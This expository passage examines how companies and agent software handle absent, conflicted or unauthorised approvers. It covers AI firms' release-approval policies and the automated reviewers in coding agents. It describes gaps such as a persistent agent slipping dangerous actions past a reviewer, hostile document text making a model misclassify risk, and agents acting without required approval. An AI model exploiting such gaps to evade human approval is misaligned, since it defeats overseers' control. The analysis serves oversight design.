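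The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) Federal Continuity Directive 1 of 2017 set requirements for both. Agencies had to list positions instead of named people, so that the list would still work after someone changed jobs. They were to include at least three successors where possible, preferably with one in a different location. Each delegation had to state which powers it covered, any exceptions, whether the delegate could pass those powers on, and what would cause it to start and end. In FEMA's usual formula, a delegation starts when the normal channels of direction are disrupted and ends when they resume.

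That formula is too vague for an approval gate, where software may have to work out who can decide at 3 a.m. The retailer could instead specify that if the head of database operations is on leave or hasn't answered within 15 minutes, the deputy may approve restoring an earlier software version, but not deleting live data. The deputy may not pass this power on, and it ends when the head returns or after two weeks, whichever comes first. The two-week limit matters because the head might return and forget to end the delegation.

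Approvers can give notice of a holiday, but an accident may leave them unable to tell anyone they are absent. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution covers both cases. A president can transfer power to the vice president with a written declaration and take it back with another, as Joe Biden did for 85 minutes during a medical procedure in November 2021. If the president can't make the declaration, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can. An organisation similarly needs a way to transfer an approver's authority without that person's involvement, such as after a time limit or by their manager's decision.

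A fixed order of succession also helps with conflicts of interest, because a conflicted approver can't choose a friendly replacement. However, the next person on the list may have the same conflict. If the deputy helped write the clean-up script, the request should pass to the third person on the list. So each time a request moves down the list, the retailer has to check that the new approver has no conflict and has authority over this kind of action.

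### Approvals given without authority

If the manager from the reporting team, who has no authority over live systems, approves the deletion anyway, the approval may be *void*, meaning that it never had any legal effect. Alternatively, the retailer may be able to *ratify* it, which means adopting it afterwards as if it had been authorised from the start. Which outcome applies depends mainly on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The "agents" in this law are people and organisations, not software, and it applies directly to the manager as the retailer's employee.

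The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, allows a company to ratify most unauthorised acts. The company must accept the whole act, and the ratification isn't binding if the company didn't know that it was missing important facts. Ratification can also come too late, for example if the other side has already withdrawn. It doesn't have to be explicit. If the manager had approved an agent's purchase order and the retailer knowingly kept the goods, the retailer would probably have ratified the purchase. Even without ratification, the order might bind the retailer under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, if the retailer's own conduct had led the supplier reasonably to believe that the manager had authority.

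US public bodies face tighter limits. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the Federal Election Commission asked the Supreme Court to hear a case, but only the Solicitor General could authorise that request. The Solicitor General approved it after the 90-day deadline had passed, and the Court dismissed the case because someone who ratifies an act must still have the power to perform it at the time of ratification.

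Congress went further in the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which limits who may temporarily fill senior government posts. If an unlawfully serving official performs certain duties of a vacant office, the action has "no force or effect" and nobody may ratify it. In *Kajmowicz v. Whitaker* (2022), a federal appeals court confined this ban to duties that the law reserves for one officer, so it let a later attorney general ratify a gun regulation that an acting attorney general had issued. Organisations could similarly decide in advance which approvals only one role can give, and bar anyone from ratifying those approvals if someone without authority gives them.

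The AI Act allows police to request authorisation for facial recognition after they have started using it, under certain conditions. Under Article 26(10), police who use it on recorded footage to search for a suspect must request authorisation from a court or similar authority beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. The article sets a deadline for the request but not for the answer, so it leaves open how long a search may continue while police wait for a decision. For live facial recognition in public places, Article 5 lets police start without authorisation only in urgent cases, and they must request it within 24 hours.

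UK law makes a comparable exception for law enforcement bodies. They may skip the usual safeguards for a solely automated decision if, for instance, informing a suspect would harm an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. Ordinary UK organisations can't rely on this exception. If an employer's software stops a worker's sick pay and a manager signs off the next day, the decision still counts as made without human involvement, because the ICO expects that involvement before the decision applies.

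Ratification can settle who is responsible for an act, but it does little for safety. It won't restore 4,000 deleted records, and a manager who knows that nothing went wrong will find it easy to agree afterwards. If ratification becomes routine, staff will also learn that they can ignore the limits on their authority. An organisation should therefore treat an unauthorised approval as no approval. If the action hasn't run, the request should go to someone with authority. If it has run, that person should examine the evidence available at the time and decide whether to keep or reverse the result. The log should then show both the original approval and the later decision.

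## AI companies' rules for their own approvers

Before an AI company releases a powerful model or lets its staff use one internally, someone, usually an executive, has to decide that the risks are acceptable. That decision covers everything the model might later do for millions of users. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists internal and external oversight among the features the policies share, but adds that each policy takes its own approach. Anthropic and OpenAI publish enough detail to compare what happens when an approver is absent, has a conflict of interest, exceeds their authority or rejects the advice of safety staff.

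### How each company approves a model

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Every three to six months, the company's experts write a *risk report* on its models and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The report and the criticism go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send their decision, the report and the criticism to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

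The Officer approves risk reports separately from model releases, which fall under the duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Anthropic doesn't publish a report with each new model, and many of the models in a report are already public. If Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable, but by then the model has been in use for weeks or months.

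OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties approval more closely to individual models. It applies when a model could plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Staff send a report on the model's abilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision, though the Board's Safety and Security Committee can review it and the Board can reverse it.

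These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on complying with Californian and EU law, still refers readers to them, but they may have changed since. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", its highest risk level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity.

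### When an approver is absent

Anthropic's policy doesn't provide for the Officer's temporary absence. The company promises to maintain the position, which would oblige it to fill a vacancy, but it names no deputy for an Officer who is ill for two weeks, and no substitute for the CEO. If a model were ready for release during those two weeks, the CEO might claim the power to approve it alone, or an informal stand-in might sign. The safer reading is that the release has to wait, because the policy gives nobody else the Officer's power to approve it. Anthropic should still be able to take urgent protective steps in the meantime, because the policy lets it pause development or deployment whenever it sees fit.

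The same policy handles complaints better than approvals when the Officer is away. Staff who suspect a breach can report it to the Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under the Officer. A named deputy, with written limits on what they can approve, would let approvals continue in the Officer's absence too.

OpenAI's CEO can designate a substitute, which covers the simplest kind of absence. But the framework sets no conditions on the choice, so the CEO could designate an executive whose bonus depends on the launch, for an unlimited time and without telling the Board. OpenAI could easily require written limits and an end date, as US government agencies do. The framework also has no rule for when the CEO falls ill before designating anyone, so the Board would presumably have to step in.

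OpenAI's leadership can decide on a release without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so absent advisers can't hold it up. The framework also specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The group's chair makes its final decisions, so disagreement among members needn't delay its advice. When a severe risk develops suddenly, the group can review it on a fast track while the chair works with leadership on an immediate response. These rules help avoid delays, but they also allow a release to go ahead with no advice at all, even if only because the advisers were away or needed another week.

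OpenAI is stricter about staffing in its security rules, which call for staff to be on call around the clock to handle incidents. A new release can usually wait until Monday, so approving one may not need the same cover. But an approver with the power to withdraw a dangerous model should always be reachable, because that decision can't be delayed.

The framework also suggests a test for agents that need approval for individual actions. It lists forced human approval as a possible safeguard against a model that pursues harmful goals. To show that such a safeguard works, OpenAI could either block everything its monitoring software flags or produce studies showing that people with the relevant expertise reliably understand the warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. A competent approver who took six hours to answer would fail this test if the harm occurred within two hours.

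Both companies may soon need approvers more often. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, continues. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research and internal use as well as public release. If someone must sign off at each stage, a missing approver could leave expensive computers idle, and the pressure to proceed without one will grow.

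### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic's most precise conflict-of-interest rules apply to outsiders who review its risk reports. Anthropic bars the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and everyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works at Anthropic. Anthropic also wants reviewers to have reasons to be candid. For example, they shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies.

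Most of these tests are easy to check, like the fixed grounds on which US judges must step aside. The test on dependence is weaker, because a group that earned 90% of its income from AI companies would not depend on them *entirely* but would still have a lot to lose by offending them. The Trust provides some protection, because it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It gained that power in April 2026, along with the power to request a review, according to Anthropic's online change log (Anthropic, 2026).

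Outside review is compulsory only when the Trust requests it or when a report meets two conditions: it covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and its public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Even then, Anthropic doesn't need the reviewer's approval to proceed. It sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, so it may have acted on the report before the reviewer finds a mistake. The company hopes eventually to complete outside reviews before it acts.

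No comparable rules cover the two people who approve the reports. The CEO and the first two Officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, all co-founded Anthropic. Anyone with shares in the company would fail the test for outside reviewers. Recusal can't resolve a conflict that every senior employee shares, so the practical remedy is to give people outside management a say.

Anthropic requires both the Board and the Trust to approve the risk report if *marginal risk analysis* plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous. Extra approval is useful here because the argument is tempting for any company that fears falling behind, and each company can use it to justify following the others. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role,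 so the CEO and the Officer could describe its role as minor and approve the decision themselves. The Board and the Trust would see the report and could object, but only after the two people whose judgement the rule is meant to check had given their approval.

OpenAI deals with the same temptation by limiting what its leaders may decide. It may relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's less protected model only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are demanding, but the framework doesn't add a new approver to judge whether the company has met them.

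Conflicts also arise when staff complain about an approver. Under Anthropic's December 2025 reporting policy, complaints about the Officer went to the company's President. The July 2026 text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires at least one recipient of such complaints to be a Board member. This is an improvement on paper, because directors oversee management, including the President, but the rule doesn't require the director to be independent. Daniela Amodei, the CEO's sister, was both President and a director when Anthropic wrote the 2025 policy, so the same person could satisfy both versions. Requiring the recipient to be a director with no management job would close this gap, and would matter most for a complaint that the CEO and the Officer had broken the rules together.

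OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no recusal rule for the CEO, the CEO's substitute or the Safety Advisory Group. The company has dealt with one conflict by changing a committee's membership. In September 2024, it announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent Board committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. TIME reported that the CEO, Sam Altman, left the committee, where he could have ended up reviewing his own decisions.

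In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, who led its alignment research until 2021, was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the Foundation's announcement says he will be a non-voting observer there. An easily misread footnote adds that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

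Christiano is Senior Technical Advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. His promise most naturally means that he will step aside from this work in government but can still take part in the committee's decisions about OpenAI. The promise extends beyond OpenAI because recusal from OpenAI matters alone would have left him able to evaluate its competitors' models. The government therefore loses an experienced evaluator in the field it hired him for.

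OpenAI is also trying out outside assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that will examine its models and safeguards. The pilot's protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Restricted access would make the assessors' independence less useful, because they could not see all the evidence.

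### Decisions outside an approver's authority

Companies have sometimes released models without a review that their own rules required. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework specifies what should happen to a model after someone approves it without authority. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that the public has downloaded, so the check on the approver's authority has to come before release.

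Anthropic relies mainly on checks after the fact. It investigates reports of breaches, updates the Board on them every quarter and tells the Board promptly if a confirmed breach creates a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. OpenAI also promises to investigate and correct breaches, and its employees can report concerns under a revised policy published in January (OpenAI, 2026). None of these commitments requires either company to suspend the model while it investigates.

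It can also be unclear who has authority. If OpenAI's staff aren't sure whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination. But leadership makes "all final decisions" and can act without the group. Suppose an executive calls a new model a minor update and releases it without telling the group. The executive could cite leadership's power to make all final decisions, and the group could reply that it had the right to decide whether a review was necessary. The group has the better argument, because its power to settle doubtful cases would be useless if an executive could settle them first.

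At Anthropic, the Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means, presumably including the extent of the Officer's own powers. But while the CEO and the Officer can propose changes to the policy, the Board has to approve them in consultation with the Trust, so the two approvers can't make a breach legitimate by rewriting the rule they broke.

Different parts of a company may also have overlapping powers. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the most serious risks, while the parent organisation's CEO makes the final decision on releases. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't explain whose decision would stand if the Irish directors objected to a release the CEO had approved. OpenAI could resolve such a dispute by holding the model back in the EU until the directors and the CEO agreed.

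A reorganisation can blur responsibilities further. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. In an update to *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI denied disbanding it. The company said it had separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Specialists may well assess their own subjects better. But a model could pose a moderate risk in each area and a serious one in combination, so the Safety Advisory Group needs someone with the authority to assess the combined risk.

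Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate most AI research, companies should restrict what their employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with internal models. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other companies don't.

### Should executives be able to overrule safety advisers?

OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and accept the remaining risk themselves. The company's framework requires models with "High" capabilities to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. But if the advisers judge the safeguards insufficient and the CEO disagrees, the CEO's judgement prevails unless the Board intervenes.

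Anthropic has no rule for a disagreement between the CEO and the Officer. Under the policy, the two decide together, and the Officer's duties include approving releases, so the natural reading is that the Officer can block a release by refusing to agree. But the policy doesn't specify who appoints the Officer or who can dismiss them. A CEO who could replace the Officer at will could get around a refusal by appointing someone more likely to agree.

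One argument for letting executives overrule advisers is accountability. When one person makes the final decision, the Board and the courts know whom to question, but members of a committee with a veto can each blame the others. A veto can also cause deadlock, and the delay may hurt people outside the company, for example when a new model could help hospitals find security flaws before criminals do. Advisers have biases too, since they may expect blame for a disaster but none for holding back a useful product.

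The argument against this is that executives profit from releases while other people bear most of the possible harm. The timeout rule's threshold, B/(H + B), helps show how large this problem is. Suppose a harmful release would cost $200 billion (H), a scale OpenAI defines as severe harm, and delaying a harmless one would cost $400 million (B).

| Who decides | Harm counted | Cost of delay counted | Highest risk they would accept |
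|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | $200 billion | $400 million | 0.2% |
| An executive who counts only the company's own losses | $20 billion | $400 million | 2% |
| An adviser who gives delay a tenth of its weight | $200 billion | $40 million | 0.02% |

If the chance of harm is 1%, the executive would release the model even though the full comparison favours holding it back. If it is 0.1%, the adviser would block the release even though the full comparison favours it. All three could be honest and agree on every fact, so better evidence alone won't settle such a dispute. The figures are invented for illustration.

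The executive's bias is more dangerous because a catastrophe can't be undone, while a mistaken delay usually ends when the company gathers more evidence. OpenAI's rules make the problem worse by letting its leaders appoint the advisers, who serve one-year terms. Short terms bring in fresh views, as the company intends, but an adviser who wants another term has a reason not to annoy the person who grants it.

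OpenAI's strongest safeguard is its Board. Under commitments made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. Directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. These powers are substantial, but they depend on the directors learning of a dispute in time. The Preparedness Framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, but it doesn't require anyone to alert the committee when the CEO rejects the group's advice. Employees may request a summary of the group's recommendation, and the company publishes its reasons for a major release, but it doesn't have to mention any objection in them.

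Anthropic handles this part better. It sends internal criticism of a risk report to the Board and the Trust along with the decision, and it shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. An executive who ignores a serious objection therefore has to expect directors, trustees and many colleagues to find out.

Avoiding deadlock justifies much less power than OpenAI gives its CEO. It is a strong reason to let one executive order protective steps, such as withdrawing a model, at once. But deadlock over a release only delays it, and the Board can break the tie. A better rule would let either the CEO or the safety advisers stop a release, and would require the Board's approval to proceed over the advisers' objection. The CEO would remain accountable for the proposal, but people with less to gain from the launch would make the final decision. Each company should also record every disagreement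 and its outcome. Neither company's rules require it to count how often executives reject safety advice, so a CEO could reject it at every launch without anyone noticing the pattern.

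## What approval software does with unanswered or unauthorised requests

Developers usually build approval gates from ready-made components that pause the agent, preserve the request if a computer crashes, and resume the agent when an answer arrives. But developers must usually write their own code to send an unanswered request to someone else or to check that the person who answers is authorised to do so.

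### What the products do and what they leave out

Four companies' instructions are clear enough to compare. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers several services. One, Step Functions, runs a series of tasks and can pause a task until another program returns its *task token*, a code that identifies the paused task. Another, Bedrock Agents, passes the proposed action to the developer's own application, which asks the user. Microsoft's *Approval Workflows* is a tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* is a sample program for a platform that lets long tasks continue after a crash. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes similar tools.

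| Product | Waiting limit | Outcome at timeout | Escalation route | Check on who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Step Functions | The developer sets it; without one, the agent can stall indefinitely | The developer chooses, typically to block the action | The developer can route expired requests to a second reviewer or a manager | Left to the approval application |
| AWS Bedrock Agents | Left to the developer's application | Left to the application | Left to the application | Left to the application |
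| Microsoft toolkit | 300 seconds in the tutorial | Refusal in the tutorial; the developer can choose approval | None shown | Records a name and can require several approvers; no check of authority shown |
| Temporal sample | 5 minutes by default, but it can wait indefinitely | Cancels the action | Left to the developer | Checks which request the answer is for; no check of authority shown |
| Cloudflare Workflows | 7 days in the example, but it can wait for months | Left to the developer | In the example, a reminder after 4 hours and escalation after 24 | Can stop one user ID from approving twice; no check of authority shown |

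A safe timeout doesn't help if the request never reaches the approval step. In Microsoft's tutorial, the policy allows any tool that no rule mentions, so the agent can write files without review. If a developer gave the agent a tool for deleting customer accounts and forgot to add a rule, no approver would receive a request. AWS recommends using fixed rules, not a language model, to make the final decision on which actions need approval. Otherwise, hostile text in a document the agent has read could cause the model to classify a dangerous action as low-risk.

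Cloudflare's first example waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense, then processes the expense without checking that an approval arrived. A later example does check, and stops with an error if the result is empty, which implies that an expired wait returns an empty result. If so, the first program fails open by processing an expense nobody approved, and developers who copy it could adopt that behaviour without choosing it.

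The examples also do little to establish who is approving. Microsoft's tutorial passes the approver's email address to the software as ordinary text. Cloudflare's sample web page sends the name "admin" with every approval, whoever clicks the button. Cloudflare's code for multiple approvers compares user IDs, so a person who could supply two IDs would count as two approvers.

These are teaching examples, and a real product would normally take the name from a login system. But the retailer's reporting manager could log in too, so the software must also check whether the person's current role permits the action. The approval application is a good place for this check because, in AWS's design, it holds the credentials that resume the task, and reviewers can act only through it.

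### A sound request, step by step

Suppose that at 2 p.m. the retailer's agent proposes to delete the 4,000 duplicate customer records. A sound process has ten steps.

1. Record the exact action. The software saves the list of records and a *hash* of the clean-up script, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. AWS also recommends saving the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before notifying anyone.
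2. Name the eligible roles. The request goes to whoever currently holds the role of live-database approver. The head of database operations and the senior administrator qualify, but the reporting manager doesn't.
3. Exclude the requester and anyone else with a stake, such as the engineer who wrote the script. The agent must not be able to approve its own request either. In its automatic mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default may not approve its own code changes or send keystrokes to its own interface, according to Anthropic.
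4. Set a deadline and an outcome. The software will refuse the deletion at 4 p.m. if nobody has decided.
5. Notify the approver. The message links to a page where the approver can log in, read the saved details and answer. The software records whether the message arrived, so that the retailer can later tell an approver who ignored a request from one who never received it.
6. Escalate before the deadline. The head of database operations is on leave, so at 3 p.m. the software asks the senior administrator, after checking that person's authority and conflicts too. In Step Functions, the first reviewer's timeout triggers the escalation. The second reviewer therefore needs a separate time limit, or the request could stall at the next level.
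7. Take the decision. At 3:20 the administrator can approve, refuse or change the request. If the administrator cuts the deletion to 500 records, the software saves the smaller action as a new version and discards the old one.
8. Recheck authority and the state of the world. The database is busy, so the deletion can't start until 3:50. If the administrator's shift ended at 3:30, the approval can stand. If the retailer suspended their account at 3:30 because someone may have stolen the password, it can't. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* has a stricter rule, which counts only powers that haven't expired and that everyone in the chain of delegation holds.
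9. Execute the action once, even if the software receives two approvals or loses its connection halfway through.
10. Log everything, including silence. AWS asks for the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the decision and any escalation. The sample audit table from Cloudflare accepts only "approved" and "rejected", so a manager looking for absent approvers would find no trace of them there.

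The 300-second timeout in Microsoft's tutorial would leave little time for step 6. Microsoft defends refusing requests that time out by arguing that an unimportant action wouldn't have needed escalation. But delay can be the worse mistake, as with the rollback during the sale.

### Late, duplicate and outdated approvals

If the administrator opens the request at 4:05 and clicks "approve", the click should have no effect, because the software refused the deletion at 4:00. The screen should show that the deletion was refused, or the administrator will believe that the records are gone. Temporal's sample accepts an answer only if it includes the ID of the pending request, so an old approval can't release a newer action. The retailer could offer a button to resubmit the deletion, but this should create a new request and repeat all the checks.

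A late click can also make the log misleading. Cloudflare's sample writes "approved" in the audit table before it tells the paused task to continue. If the task has already expired, the log will contain an approval for an action that never ran. When a click and a deadline arrive almost together, the software should record whichever it processes first and reject the other. Otherwise the agent might receive a refusal and start on a different plan while the original deletion goes ahead.

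If the rules require two approvers, the software must not count one person's double click as two approvals. If they require only one, a second approval must not run the action again. An action can also repeat without a second click. Suppose the agent pays a supplier, but the connection fails before the bank's confirmation arrives. The software may treat the payment as failed and send it again. The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique code sent with the payment that lets the bank recognise and ignore a repeat. After an approval, a coding tool from Cloudflare runs the agent's program again from the beginning, but it takes the results of completed steps from a saved log instead of repeating them.

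If two approvers disagree about an action as hard to undo as the deletion, the refusal should stand until someone with authority over both of them decides.

An approval becomes outdated if the action or its effects change. Saving the command doesn't always prevent this. For instance, a command may delete whichever folder a variable names, and the variable may change after the approval. In automatic mode, Anthropic's reviewer blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if it can't determine from the conversation which folder the variable names. The block clears when the agent writes the exact path into the command.

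The state of the world is harder to specify. The retailer should check only the facts the decision depended on: whether the list still contains the same 4,000 records, whether each is still a duplicate, and whether anyone has banned changes to the database. A live customer database changes every minute, so if any change cancelled the approval, the deletion would never run. If the list has grown to 9,000 records, the software can delete the 4,000 approved ones and send a new request for the rest.

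### Approval on a separate device

*Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard (Fernandez, 2021), lets an application ask someone to confirm their identity and authorise a request on another device, such as a phone. Approvers may therefore be able to respond when they are away from their desks. Developers can use CIBA for AI agents' requests, although it was not written for agents.

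The application sends a request that identifies exactly one person. The server replies with a request ID and a compulsory expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the standard's example. The application then either asks the server for the result at intervals, five seconds apart unless the server sets a different minimum, or waits for the server to contact it. When the application asks, the server can return an approval or one of these responses:

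| Response | Meaning | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
| authorization_pending | The person hasn't answered yet | Ask again after the interval |
| slow_down | The person hasn't answered yet | Add at least five seconds to the interval |
| expired_token | The time ran out | Make a new request if it still needs an answer |
| access_denied | The person refused | Treat the request as refused |

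Separate codes for expiry and refusal let an approval gate handle the two differently. The retailer can reasonably ask the next person on its list after an expiry, but doing so after a refusal would let the agent keep looking for a more lenient approver. The server can also return access_denied before contacting anyone, if it doesn't allow that type of request, so the log should show whether a person saw the request. If the application relies on the server to deliver the result, the application must track the time itself, because the server doesn't have to report an expiry.

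CIBA also has some protection against false requests. An optional *binding message*, a short code such as W4SCT, appears on both devices so the user can match the phone prompt to the original request. The application can ask for a secret code that only the user knows, which stops strangers from filling the user's phone with prompts. A request ID stops working once the application has exchanged it for a successful result.

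The standard leaves the organisation to decide whether the person has authority over live data and whom to ask next. An approver also can't see from a five-character code that the request is to delete 4,000 records, so the retailer has to show the details elsewhere. Two minutes may be enough for someone expecting the prompt, but it is too short for an approver who has to read a script.

### From an automated reviewer back to a person

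Coding agents can produce hundreds of requests in a session, so Anthropic and OpenAI offer automated reviewers that answer most of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start with such a reviewer. In the company's own study, the reviewer had caught more dangerous commands than human testers did. But when the reviewer keeps refusing requests, a person needs to find out whether the agent is misbehaving or the reviewer has misunderstood the task.

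Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and users can't change these limits. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that any allowed action resets the first count, while the second continues until it reaches 20. If the user approves the action Claude Code then shows them, the automated reviewer resumes.

After repeated refusals, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows a warning and abandons the turn instead of asking. A *turn* is the work that follows a message from the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* sets the limit at three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, within one turn. A single refusal isn't a good reason to interrupt anyone, because OpenAI designed Codex to look for a safer method first. OpenAI reports that in internal use Codex finds an acceptable one more than half the time.

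The second limits behave differently. Suppose the reviewer refuses every fourth request, so the agent never reaches three refusals in a row. If all the work takes place in one turn, Codex stops at the 40th review and Claude Code asks for help at the 80th. If the reviewer refuses every tenth request, any 50 reviews contain only five refusals, so Codex never stops, but Claude Code asks for help at the 200th review. A running total is better at catching an agent that misbehaves occasionally over a long session. It also counts requests the reviewer refuses by mistake, but these accumulate slowly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 0.4% rate of false alarms, and at that rate 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 actions.

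These handovers require a person, but developers can also run Claude Code from a script with nobody watching. Anthropic originally wrote that such a run ended when it reached either limit. Anthropic's current rules block the action but let the agent keep working, unless the developer has connected a tool that can receive approval requests.

The new rule stops a few false alarms from ruining a night's work, but it gives a persistent agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the reviewer. If the reviewer had an independent 5% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, the chance that at least one got through would be 14% over three attempts and 64% over 20. Developers who leave agents unattended on important systems should therefore connect a tool that receives the requests, or end the run themselves after repeated blocks.

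Claude Code has a separate rule for commands that would delete critical folders, such as the user's home directory. In automatic mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code immediately refuses further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. This is a sensible way to handle an absent approver, because the agent doesn't lose two minutes on every attempt and the prompts resume when the user returns. However, if someone presses a key and then walks away, the agent is left waiting.

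OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* says a scripted Codex run can only read files unless the developer grants wider access beforehand. An older copy adds that Codex doesn't ask for approvals in these runs. With approvals switched off, the automated reviewer has nothing to review either. Read-only access is safe for summarising a project, but if the developer grants full access, neither a person nor the automated reviewer will check the agent's actions. OpenAI recommends full access only in a controlled environment, such as an isolated container.

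An automated reviewer can also fail to answer. OpenAI reports this to the agent separately from a refusal and tells it that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. That message is accurate, but separating timeouts from refusals may weaken the limit on repeated refusals. Anything other than a refusal resets the count of refusals in a row and, read literally, that includes a timeout. When Anthropic's servers review the action and return no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action and can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row. This is safer because an overloaded reviewer then can't keep an agent from being stopped.

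### Emergency access with later review

Some organisations let a few people bypass normal approval in an emergency and review the decision afterwards. This is called *break-glass* access. Suppose the agent finds at 3 a.m. that a web page is leaking customers' addresses, and none of the eligible approvers answers. The engineer on duty could use break-glass access to take the page offline. Unlike a timeout that lets the action proceed, break-glass access leaves the decision to a person who has looked at the situation and can explain the decision later.

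OpenAI Codex's procedure for overruling its automated reviewer is a good model of narrow access, though it isn't designed for emergencies. The user picks one recently refused action and approves it for a single retry. The approval doesn't cover similar actions, and the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. By contrast, Claude Code's *bypassPermissions* mode removes nearly all prompts and safety checks for as long as the user stays in it. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments and lets administrators disable it. An engineer who used such a mode to stop the leak would also let the agent do almost anything else without review.

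The retailer should require the engineer to name the exact action and give a reason. Emergency access should expire after perhaps 30 minutes, and the software should alert the other approvers as soon as anyone uses it. An independent colleague should review the decision the next working day, and the engineer should lose emergency access if that review doesn't happen. The agent may report an emergency but must never hold the emergency credentials.

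Emergency access should cover only protective steps that staff can reverse, such as taking a page offline or suspending an account, because a later review can't restore deleted records. Anyone who steals the credentials can also bypass approval, so the immediate alert matters more than the next day's review.

Emergency access can also become a habit. If normal approval takes 11 minutes and emergency access takes one, busy staff will be tempted to call ordinary problems emergencies. Three uses a year may well be real emergencies, but 30 a month probably mean the retailer has too few approvers or its rules are too strict. If most of those uses involve the same harmless action, the retailer can approve it in advance. AWS recommends limiting such standing approvals to a specific command or resource, keeping them revocable, and never approving all future operations of a given type.

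## Incidents in which approval broke down

In December 2025, Waymo's remote staff could not answer requests from the company's driverless taxis fast enough. In three other cases, an AI agent or a company went ahead without an approval that its own rules normally required, or with an approval that nobody can trace to a person. Approvers' conflicts of interest are harder to document.

### Driverless taxis waiting for an answer

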